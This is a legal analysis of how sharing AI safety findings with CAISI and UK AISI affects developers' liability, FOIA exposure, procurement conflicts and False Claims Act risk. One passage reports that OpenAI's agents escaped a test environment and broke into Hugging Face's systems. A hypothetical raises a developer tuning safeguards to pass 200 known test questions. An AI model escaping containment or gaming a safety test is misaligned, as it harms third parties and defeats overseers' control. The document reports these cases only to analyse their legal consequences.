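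The developer can avoid most of this problem by giving CAISI the prompts and test results but not the lawyers' memo, which CAISI has little use for. If developers keep legal advice out of their technical reports, the risk of waiving privilege gives them little reason to withhold those reports.

### A dated record and a government witness

A report to CAISI also makes it hard to dispute what the developer knew and when. A senior person probably had to approve a formal disclosure to the government, whereas the company might claim that no executive ever read an internal write-up. This matters in California, where a plaintiff seeking punitive damages from a company generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent knew of the danger or approved the conduct.

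The family's lawyers might also want the CAISI tester to testify that she warned the developer about gaps in the patch, but they may not be able to get her testimony. Since *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), federal agencies have been able to require employees to get permission before testifying, and the Commerce Department does. A federal judge can review a refusal, but a state court generally can't force a federal employee to appear.

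CAISI's written report could be used in place of a witness's testimony. In civil cases, the Federal Rules of Evidence admit factual findings from an authorized government investigation unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy. Congress has barred the use of some NIST reports in suits for damages, but the ban covers investigations of building failures, not tests of AI models.

### How knowledge affects the case

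For the family's negligence claim, the write-up shows that the developer could foresee this kind of attack. The jury would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to release the model with a patch that its staff didn't fully trust.

A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew about or, in California, could have known about from the best scientific knowledge of the time. This claim is a poor fit for the utility case because the developer's customers were the attackers. The family would therefore have to argue that the developer should have warned the utility, with which it had no dealings.

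A company's knowledge of a danger has its greatest effect on punitive damages. California allows them when clear and convincing evidence shows malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the plaintiffs used Ford's own crash tests to show that it had sold the Pinto without fixing a fuel tank it knew was vulnerable in rear collisions. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

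Much of the legal risk of sharing a finding comes from what the developer does afterward. A developer that promptly told CAISI about the flaw could answer the charge of conscious disregard by saying that it had asked experts to check the patch. That answer would be weaker if the developer released the model before the tester had finished. If the tester said that the patch didn't work and the developer released the model anyway, the family would have better evidence than if the developer had shared nothing.

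A developer can also be sued for failing to report what it found. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content, without telling the police, and she had opened a second account. British Columbia's government and victims' families are suing the company in California. The province alleges that OpenAI was negligent in not alerting the police after detecting the conversations (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI has said that the material did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. It also told the court that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). If the court disagrees,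 a developer that learns of a specific threat could face more liability for keeping quiet than for reporting it. Such a duty would be harder to apply to a general weakness in a model, such as the one in the utility write-up, because it doesn't involve a particular attacker or victim.

### Suits against AI developers in 2026

Most American suits over physical harm from AI concern what a chatbot said to a user. A court in San Francisco is handling a group of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The group began with 12 suits. The motion to combine them described eight, five of them for wrongful death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more in October and expect those to join the group.

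It isn't settled whether product liability law applies at all. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in these cases, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the product claims could fail if the court accepts this. OpenAI made a similar argument in Florida, where families are suing over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and in late November it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims as well (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). A federal judge in Florida had earlier let design and warning claims against Character Technologies go forward, but that case settled before any ruling on their merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the judge's decision as a pleading-stage decision only.

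Internal safety records are central to one California suit against OpenAI. The plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. Her complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), claims that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, and that an employee restored it the next day. She cites the flag as proof that OpenAI knew he was dangerous. These are allegations, but they show how a plaintiff can use a company's own monitoring against it even when it never shared the result with the government.

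State attorneys general have relied on what OpenAI disclosed publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, 15 states demanded an explanation in a letter that cited press reports (Iowa Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*). Alabama followed with a subpoena. On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had overstated the safety of its products. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa added a separate count about its testing of autonomous agents. Arkansas asked the court to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's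 *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

These suits are evidence that admissions create legal risk. But OpenAI couldn't have kept this incident secret by saying nothing. According to the attorneys general's letter, reported in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its agent was responsible. The suits also concern public statements, so they are weak evidence about the legal risk of confidential reports to an evaluator.

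No reported ruling in these cases appears to have turned on a developer's own safety tests. The closest is a December 3 order in the Tumbler Ridge suits, in which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations under seal. She let OpenAI black out little more than a name and instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited a Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and a federal statute on stored communications. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that she found the company had not shown that the statute applied to ChatGPT. The order concerned public access to court filings, not what OpenAI had to produce. Still, a developer can't count on a court to keep embarrassing records confidential once they become part of a case.

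### Freedom-of-information requests

The family's lawyers, a reporter or a competitor could also ask CAISI for the write-up. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside the government.

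For decades, many courts applied this exemption only if release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a South Dakota newspaper sought the amounts individual stores received from the food stamp program. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

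A safety finding that a developer shares under a confidentiality clause should meet this test if it counts as "commercial", which it probably does. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit treated manufacturers' safety data on medical devices as commercial because the manufacturers needed the data to win approval for their products. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), it let nuclear regulators withhold safety reports that an industry group had given them voluntarily. But in 2023 it held that information doesn't become commercial merely because its release would hurt a business. A requester could use this ruling to argue that an incident report isn't commercial even if its release would embarrass the developer.

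Exemption 4 also doesn't cover information that evaluators produce themselves. If the CAISI tester finds new prompts that defeat the patch, the government has created that information, not obtained it from the developer. CAISI might withhold it under another exemption, such as the one for classified information. The most useful protection is in 15 U.S.C. 3710a, the statute on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which federal laboratories work with outside partners without paying them. Officials may not disclose confidential commercial information that a partner supplies. The laboratory may also protect results of the joint work for up to five years, including by exempting them from FOIA, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them.

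It is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements are CRADAs. NIST required members of its AI safety consortium to sign CRADAs, but it described the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. Those agreements could still be CRADAs, because the statute defines a CRADA by what each side contributes to a research project, and joint evaluation of a model could fit. NIST appears not to have published the agreements, so outsiders can't check whether they invoke the statute. A developer negotiating a new agreement would benefit from a clause that explicitly invokes it.

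Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a developer's confidential information without legal authority can also lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue directly under this act but can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully. Together, these laws make a routine public release of the write-up unlikely, but they don't make it privileged in the family's lawsuit, so the developer would still have to produce its own copy.

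### From the evaluator to enforcement agencies and the White House

Laws against public release do less to stop officials from sharing a finding with each other. The Trade Secrets Act punishes only disclosures that no law authorizes, and it is doubtful whether it covers exchanges between agencies on official business. The CRADA statute bars disclosure but doesn't specify whether giving information to another agency counts as disclosure. Under the FTC Act, 15 U.S.C. 48, federal departments must give the FTC their records about a company if the FTC requests them and the president directs the departments to comply. CAISI doesn't seem to have a general duty to refer a company's suspected violations to an enforcement agency, but little in the law clearly prevents it from doing so unless its agreements forbid referral.

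On September 30 the FTC confirmed an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that it had opened over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. These seek marketing materials and documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relied on an Axios source for the details. Both kinds of document are relevant because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. If the utility developer had advertised strong protection against hacking while its staff doubted the patch, the write-up would help prove deception. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can seek an order that carries penalties for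 later violations.

The FTC can demand the write-up without CAISI's help. A tip from CAISI would mainly tell the FTC what to ask for, and a broad demand for records on safety incidents and safeguards might produce the write-up even without a tip. As with private plaintiffs, sharing affects how soon the FTC learns of the finding more than whether it can get the evidence.

The Justice Department has created a more direct channel to other agencies. On November 5, 2026, it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, established by an October 13 memorandum. The task force organizes the department's civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, recommends priorities and will develop guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures. According to National Law Review, it is also the department's main point of contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force and, where appropriate, with other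 agencies.

This doesn't mean that prosecutors are looking for findings to use against developers. The memorandum emphasizes misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, though it also mentions companies that engage in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It calls for policies that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Under the memorandum, prosecutors are also to notify the task force, on request, when they want to open an AI case and before they file charges or settle. According to the National Law Review article, such notice is likely to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their side. The task force could therefore make it easier for a finding to reach prosecutors but harder for them to act on it.

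CAISI's independence is in doubt. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing assessments of models while they carried out the president's executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarized a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. On November 8 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House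 didn't respond to specific questions about the center. CAISI had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

These accounts suggest a risk that officials who can influence a model's release will see a developer's finding soon after the tester does, though none describes CAISI passing a finding to the FTC or to prosecutors. Analysts cited by Hindustan Times thought companies might worry that security officials would deem a model risky and slow its deployment. For a frontier developer, a delay of a few weeks could cost far more than the expected liability in the worked example.

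Critics interviewed by the Associated Press feared the opposite, that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. That would reduce the legal danger to developers, but it would also make telling CAISI about a flaw less useful. The halt in publication already makes plaintiffs less likely to learn of a finding from CAISI. OpenAI, at least, doesn't appear to want a weaker CAISI, since it urged officials to preserve the center's power and policymakers to give it more money. OpenAI would have little reason to do this if it saw CAISI mainly as a source of legal risk, though it may simply prefer CAISI to the security agencies.

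### European and British rules

European courts have generally given plaintiffs much less access to a defendant's files than American courts have. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will narrow this difference. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person needs to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

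If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

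If the ventilator patient had lived in Germany, her family could therefore seek the write-up from the developer, which would gain little by refusing. The attackers' part in her death wouldn't by itself reduce the developer's liability for a defective model. But the utility couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses, because only natural persons can claim under it.

As under any strict liability rule, sharing the write-up with an evaluator adds less exposure than it would in an American negligence case. A developer can defend itself by showing that the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes this defense. A developer whose own staff had found the flaw before release would struggle to use this defense, whether or not it had told a government about the finding.

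People can request records from UK AISI under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 because it is part of a government department. The Act exempts information that the institute received from a developer if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. The exemptions for commercial interests and national security are more relevant to UK AISI's own test results, and both require officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. No statute specifically governs what UK AISI may pass to regulators. A duty of confidence can restrict sharing, but courts recognize an exception when disclosure serves the public interest. A serious danger to the electricity supply would be a strong case for that exception.

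English courts are also more willing to accept selective waiver. In *Property Alliance Group v. Royal Bank of Scotland* (2015), the High Court let a bank keep its privilege in documents it had shown to regulators on confidential terms. So a developer can give UK AISI its lawyers' memo with less risk of having to produce it in an English lawsuit. But if the ventilator patient's family sues in California, they can argue that the developer waived privilege there by showing the memo to the British government.

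## Conflict-of-interest rules for developers that help design government tests

A developer that sells to the government can also lose contracts because of how it helped the government test AI. American procurement rules limit what a company may sell after it has helped an agency decide what to buy. These limits depend on the developer's role in the purchase, whereas negligence depends largely on what it knew. A developer that reports a flaw has only supplied information. If it also writes a test for that flaw, and an agency then requires bidders to pass the test, the developer may have given itself an advantage over other bidders.

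An organizational conflict of interest exists when a contractor's other work could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. The main rules are in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases. They require the contracting officer, the official responsible for a purchase, to look for conflicts early and resolve the significant ones before awarding the contract.

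### Three kinds of conflict

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests from losing bidders, has long sorted these conflicts into three kinds. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, which write the federal procurement rules (the FAR), used the same three in a proposed rule of January 2025, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025).

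A company has a "biased ground rules" conflict of interest when, while performing one government contract, it influences the requirements or evaluation criteria for another. An AI developer would have this conflict if the Army paid it to write the hacking test the Army uses to choose which model to buy, even if the developer didn't mean to favor its own model.

Unequal access to information arises when the government gives one bidder useful information that the others lack. A developer that advised the Army on the purchase and saw the secret pass mark would have this advantage.

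Impaired objectivity arises when a company's interests could distort the advice it gives the government. For example, an agency might pay a developer to grade the safety of several models, including the developer's own.

### What the current rules forbid

Section 9.505-1 of the FAR applies to contractors that direct the design of a system without having overall responsibility for building it. They may not supply the system or its major components, or work for a company that does. Directing the design means doing substantially all of several tasks, including setting specifications, developing test requirements, evaluating test data and supervising design. A developer that only wrote a test would be doing one of these tasks, so this section probably wouldn't apply. The ban also covers only that system. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that directs work on a submarine's power plant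 can't supply parts for it but can still sell the Navy a navigation system.

Section 9.505-2 matters more to AI developers because it covers companies that write requirements. A contractor that writes complete specifications for an existing kind of item, for use in a competitive purchase, may not supply that item for a reasonable period, which must last at least as long as the first production contract.

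The same section has a broader rule for work statements, which describe what the supplier must do. A contractor that helps prepare a work statement, or provides material "leading directly, predictably, and without delay" to one, may not supply the system or services. The rule does not apply if the contractor is the only source, took part in the development and design work, or was one of several contractors that helped prepare the statement.

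Under section 9.505-3, an agency may not hire a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards that ensure objectivity. Section 9.505-4 requires a contractor that sees other companies' secrets while advising the government to sign agreements with those companies to protect the information and use it only for its intended purpose. If CAISI hired a consulting firm to help test a model, the firm would therefore have to sign such an agreement with the model's developer. But the section isn't meant to protect information that a company gave voluntarily "without limitations on its use". A developer that emails a finding to a tester without conditions could lose this protection, so it should state the conditions first.

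Any ban on future work must end on a specific date or when an identifiable event occurs. It might end when the agency awards the first production contract, or last for the whole life of a system. The agency has to announce the proposed restriction in the solicitation, the document that invites bids, and can negotiate the final terms with the winner. A company that is paid to write specifications therefore usually knows beforehand which future work it would be giving up.

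Contracting officers can also avoid a conflict by having government staff write the requirements or by asking several companies for advice. They can mitigate unequal access to information with a firewall that separates employees who have seen sensitive information from those preparing the bid. If neither works, the head of the agency or a senior delegate can waive the rules after receiving a written request describing the extent of the conflict. The contracting officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless the conflict can't be avoided or mitigated, and must give the company a chance to respond before withholding the award.

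### The unfinished rewrite

The government proposed modernizing these rules in 2011 but withdrew the proposal in 2021. Congress returned to the subject in late 2022 with the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which ordered agencies to write new standards but set none itself, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025). That order led to the January 2025 proposal.

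Several parts of that proposal would reassure a developer that works with CAISI. An advantage gained from earlier government work, which the agencies call a "natural advantage", wouldn't by itself be a conflict. Contracting officers would need hard facts to find a conflict, and could accept a manageable risk of impaired objectivity if the benefits of hiring the company outweighed it. The definition of biased ground rules would cover only a company's influence while performing a government contract.

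Other parts would worry lawyers more. If a contracting officer thought the work might create a conflict, each bidder would have to disclose all relevant information about any conflict and represent that it had done so to the best of its knowledge. A developer might then have to decide whether to disclose two years of technical conversations with CAISI. These provisions would apply to commercial services but not commercial products. Paid access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, but a copy that the customer runs on its own computers might count as a product.

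None of this has taken effect. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire FAR, and the agencies chose to leave the conflict-of-interest proposal out. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* notes that the new text of Part 3, on improper business practices, did not implement the proposal. Crowell & Moring's *Part 3 Focus Points* reports that the government promised, in a guide to that text, to address the subject later.

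The formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, with a first set of proposed rules. According to National Law Review's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* (2026), the proposed Part 3 keeps the existing rules on conflicts of interest and on officials who leave for industry. The second set followed on September 18 and covered Part 9, which includes Subpart 9.5. The law firm Wiley found no substantive changes to the subpart, and noted in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that the agencies had incorporated another pending proposal into the overhaul but not this one. In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expected the last set before the end of the year. The interim text that agencies use during the overhaul repeats the old subpart almost word for word, so developers still have to work under the old rules. Those rules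 treat a head start as fair for companies that did development work, but have no similar provision for earlier government work in general.

### Whether reporting a finding creates a conflict

These rules restrict companies that direct, specify or evaluate government purchases, or that see other companies' secrets while advising on those purchases. No section penalizes a company for telling an agency that its own product is dangerous, so the claim that the rules deter disclosure mostly misstates what they forbid.

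Section 9.505-2 has an exemption that seems to fit this situation well. The ban on supplying an item after specifying it doesn't apply to contractors that "furnish at Government request specifications or data regarding a product they provide", even if the government paid for the data. Another exemption covers contractors that act as industry representatives and help an agency prepare or refine specifications, as long as government officials supervise and control the work. In the regulation's example, two toolmakers help refine specifications on behalf of their trade association and can still sell the tools.

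Both exemptions apply only to the ban on companies that write complete specifications, and the rule on work statements doesn't include them. A developer accused of shaping a work statement would need one of that rule's own exceptions, such as the one that applies when several contractors took part. The exemption for product data also requires a government request. A developer that volunteers a finding has no such request, but it hardly needs the exemption, because a report that a model can help someone attack a utility isn't a complete specification. It could still ask CAISI to request the finding in writing, which would take little effort on either side.

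The rule on work statements also has an exception for companies that did the development and design work. The drafters reasoned that agencies normally choose the most advanced companies for development, and that the resulting head start is unavoidable and not unfair. Frontier developers are often such companies. A developer that builds a new system for the Army and writes specifications based on that work may then supply the system. The ban is aimed more at companies that define requirements for products they haven't developed. In the regulation's example, a company that defines the performance an agency will require of a rocket fuel can't compete for the contract to develop or produce that fuel.

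### Testing agreements and "other transactions"

Subpart 9.5 probably does not apply to CAISI's testing agreements. The FAR governs acquisitions, in which the government uses appropriated funds to obtain supplies or services by contract. CAISI's announcements describe collaboration and mention no payment to developers, and NIST has said that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". If the agreements are CRADAs, it is clearer that the FAR does not apply, because the statutory definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts. A developer that helps CAISI under such an agreement is therefore probably not subject to a ban on future work.

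But a later purchase may well fall under the FAR, and its contracting officer can consider what each bidder did before. The regulation's general definition covers conflicts that result from a company's "other activities or relationships", whether or not they arose from an earlier government contract. Under Subpart 9.5, conflicts can also arise in situations it doesn't list. The lack of a contract with CAISI therefore only partly protects the developer. No clause restricts its future bids, but a later contracting officer also has no clause that defines where a restriction ends.

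The military often buys AI through "other transactions", agreements that Congress created to attract companies unwilling to accept ordinary procurement rules. In June 2025, for example, the Defense Department gave OpenAI a prototype agreement of this type worth up to $200 million. Other transactions aren't procurement contracts, so Subpart 9.5 doesn't apply, though the parties can write similar terms into the agreement. Congress did extend the Procurement Integrity Act to prototype agreements. The act bars officials and their advisers from disclosing bids and confidential information about how the government will choose a winner, and it restricts some officials' ability to take jobs with contractors.

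The FAR discourages developers from helping to design government tests, but other transactions can give them a reason to help. If the military held a competition for the prototype and the developer completed it successfully, the military can award that developer the production contract without another competition. Helping to define safety tests during the prototype stage may therefore improve a developer's chances of winning the larger contract, and a lawyer's advice not to help could lose the company business.

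Koesters and Lemons, two lawyers at Baker Donelson, write in *The Dual-Use AI Boom* that conflict-of-interest rules apply in full to AI companies entering the defense market. But they consider it unsettled how the rules apply to "collaborative innovation procurement authorities", a phrase that probably includes other transaction agreements. They also expect inspectors general, Congress and competitors to scrutinize companies that work closely with military customers. Their short opinion piece cites no case in which an AI company lost a contract over such a conflict.

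These rules also don't cover the White House accord's external auditors, because the developers hire them. The FAR doesn't require anyone to check whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic could bias its evaluation, though a contracting officer would ask a similar question about a government contractor.

### A biological-risk test in a military solicitation

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help a trained biologist correct mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. The developer tells CAISI, then helps CAISI's staff and two other developers write a test of 200 laboratory questions that measures this ability. Fourteen months later, the Army invites bids for an AI assistant for its medical researchers, and the developer wants to bid. Because the assistant will have many users, the Army will accept only models whose safeguards block nearly all answers to CAISI's 200 questions.

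Telling CAISI about the finding creates no conflict, because the developer described its own model and set no requirement for anyone. The same is true if it gave CAISI the model's scores and the prompts that produced the dangerous answers.

Helping to write the questions is a less clear case, but the developer should still be able to bid. It wasn't working under a contract to advise on a purchase, CAISI's staff supervised the work, and other companies took part. It would also be hard to show that the questions led "directly, predictably, and without delay" to an Army work statement, because the Army had announced no purchase when the developer helped write them and chose the test on its own more than a year later.

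A rival could more convincingly argue that the developer has known the questions for 14 months and could have trained its safeguards to block those 200 while missing similar ones. This is a greater problem for AI than for most products, since a truck doesn't brake better because its maker has read the test instructions. Under the January 2025 proposal, knowing the questions wouldn't count as unequal access to information, because the developer wrote them rather than getting them from the government. But the current rules are loose enough for a contracting officer to call it an unfair advantage. The Army could reduce the problem by having someone else write new questions of the same kind. Giving every bidder the original questions would also make the competition fairer, but it would make the test less useful and might spread dangerous information.

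The developer would have a much more serious conflict of interest if the Army had hired it to write the test and choose the pass mark for a purchase the Army was already planning. In a closely parallel example in the regulation, an agency pays a company to prepare performance criteria for computer equipment and must then exclude it from the first purchase based on those criteria. The developer would also have a conflict if it had seen the Army's draft solicitation while advising on it, or if the Army paid it to score the bids. A separate statute limits what contractors may do in the military's operational tests.

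A cautious lawyer might still advise the developer to stay away from CAISI's biology work. The developer has to decide before there is a solicitation, so no contracting officer can rule on the question, and CAISI can't promise how the Army will later view the work. Losing bidders have a strong incentive to allege a conflict, and a timely protest to GAO usually delays the contract for up to 100 days. Courts require hard facts to support a finding of conflict, but Turner Construction had to sue to get its contract back. The Army had taken the hospital contract away after GAO found a conflict on too little evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld an order restoring it in *Turner Construction v. United States* (2011).

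Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Army contract would bring $40 million in profit and that the developer has a 25 percent chance of winning it. If helping with the test adds a 4 percent chance that the Army excludes an otherwise winning bid, the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.04 × $40 million, or $400,000. The developer gets little in return that it can quantify, because a good test mostly benefits the public and other companies.

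Almost all of that $400,000 comes from writing the test rather than reporting the finding. The developer could report the finding, answer CAISI's questions about it and leave the test and the pass mark to others. But a lawyer who needs a rule that several hundred researchers can remember may tell them not to discuss biological risk with the government without permission. A researcher who then notices something alarming has to wait for approval or let it go. Conflict rules probably reduce disclosure mainly because companies apply them this way, since the rules themselves permit the report. There doesn't appear to be a public case of an AI developer losing a bid because it helped CAISI, so a lawyer who estimates the risk at 4 percent is guessing.

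British law deals with the developer's position more directly than American law does. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies may consult suppliers before a purchase, and must exclude a supplier only if the consultation gave it an unfair advantage that can't be avoided. European Union procurement rules also treat exclusion as a last resort, and let the company show that its earlier involvement won't distort competition. A developer that helped UK AISI write the same test could cite the Act when bidding for a British contract, whereas in the United States it has to argue from exemptions written for other situations.

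### Executives in uniform and staff who change employers

Individuals as well as companies can have conflicts of interest. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels to advise it on technology, including Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. Koesters and Lemons write that the traditional approach to compliance is probably outdated, partly because more executives are taking reserve commissions. They also consider the law on such dual roles unsettled.

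A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, fairly clearly bars federal officials from participating personally and substantially in a specific government matter that affects their own finances or their outside employer's. It covers reserve officers while they are on active duty, so an executive serving as one shouldn't recommend that the Army adopt a safety test for a purchase on which his company plans to bid. If he learns on duty what the Army plans to require, the company may have unequal access to information and would need a firewall between him and the staff who write the bid.

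The statute doesn't stop the company from reporting a safety finding through someone other than the executive. He may have to leave the room when his Army colleagues discuss how to respond, even if he understands the flaw better than anyone there. His absence could make the finding less useful, but it gives the company little reason to withhold the finding.

Staff also move between developers and evaluators. Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI, previously worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. Governments need such people because few others know how to test a frontier model. American ethics rules generally bar a new official from matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality,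 unless the agency decides otherwise. At a small center, the rule could keep the person who knows a model best from testing it.

Moves from government to developers are more likely than the reverse to affect what developers share. A CAISI tester who reads the write-up on the virus could join a rival six months later. Federal law would bar the tester from ever lobbying the government for the rival about a specific matter, such as a contract, that the tester had personally worked on. It wouldn't bar the tester from taking the job or working on the rival's safeguards. The developer would have to rely on its confidentiality terms with CAISI and on trade-secret law, and it would struggle to prove that the tester had used a particular finding. This gives the developer some reason to withhold details of how its safeguards work. It has less reason to withhold the finding that its model can help grow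 a virus, because that finding has little commercial value to a rival.

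## What military contracts require developers to disclose, and what disclosure can cost

A developer that sells a model to the military makes promises about it, but might not when it lends the model to CAISI for testing. If the developer's own tests later contradict one of those promises and it stays silent, it can be liable for several times what the government lost. But if it discloses the results, the military customer can cancel the purchase or refuse to deal with it again.

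### How the military buys and tests models

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with four leading developers. OpenAI signed a prototype agreement in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI signed theirs in July. Each agreement had a $200 million ceiling, which is the most the government could spend, not a guaranteed payment.

The military also gets models through other companies. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, through partner platforms since March 2025. A developer in such an arrangement may have to pass a warning through a contractor that has its own reasons to keep the military happy.

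In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for getting new models within 30 days of their public release and spending less time on evaluation and certification, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). A "barrier removal" team can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth also ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* (2026). Neither summary of the strategy mentions a duty for developers to share their own test results, although government testers will need those results more if they have less time.

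Before the military uses a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and performance. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and it can't see the military's prompts once the model is in use. Anthropic and the military therefore know about different failures, Anthropic from its own tests and the military from using the model in its work.

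### Contractor staff in operational tests

A federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 4171 (formerly 10 U.S.C. 2399), limits a contractor's role in testing its own weapons. Before full production, the largest weapons programs must complete an operational test, which is a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test, except by doing work that the Defense Department plans to have them do in combat, such as maintaining the system. A contractor that helped develop a system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance in the test.

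Suppose the Army builds a developer's model into a new air-defense system, and the developer knows that the model often mistakes decoys for missiles in fog. The statute bars the developer's engineers from running the test or deciding how many mistakes the Army should accept. But it doesn't stop them from giving the testers the developer's own results, describing the problem and answering questions, so that the testers can choose to run the test in fog. A lawyer would therefore be wrong to tell staff that the law requires them to avoid the testers altogether.

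The statute doesn't cover most current AI purchases, because an agreement worth up to $200 million is too small to count as a major program by itself and an office assistant isn't a weapon. Where it does apply, the testers may depend heavily on what developers tell them, because Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, in May 2025.

### A model sold as 95 percent accurate

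Under the False Claims Act, contractors who knowingly make false claims for government money must pay a multiple of the damages, plus penalties. Congress passed the law in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. Koesters and Lemons warn that statements about an AI model's accuracy, its bias, how often it invents answers, or its human controls could each lead to a lawsuit.

In a hypothetical example, a developer sells the Army a model that identifies vehicles in drone images for $20 million, payable in four equal invoices. The developer's staff believe the model is 95 percent accurate and say so in the proposal. After signing the contract but before sending the first invoice, they test the model on new images and it scores 88 percent. For every 10,000 images, the Army will get 1,200 mistakes instead of the 500 it expected.

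The Army must first show that the developer made a false or misleading claim. If the contract requires 95 percent accuracy on images like those in the new test, an invoice for the full price could mislead the Army even if it doesn't mention accuracy. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a request for payment can be a misleading half-truth when it describes what the seller provided but omits a failure to meet an important requirement. The developer would have a defense if the 95 percent referred to a named public benchmark and the new images were harder, because both figures could then be true. Many disputes over AI would probably depend on what the parties meant by "accurate".

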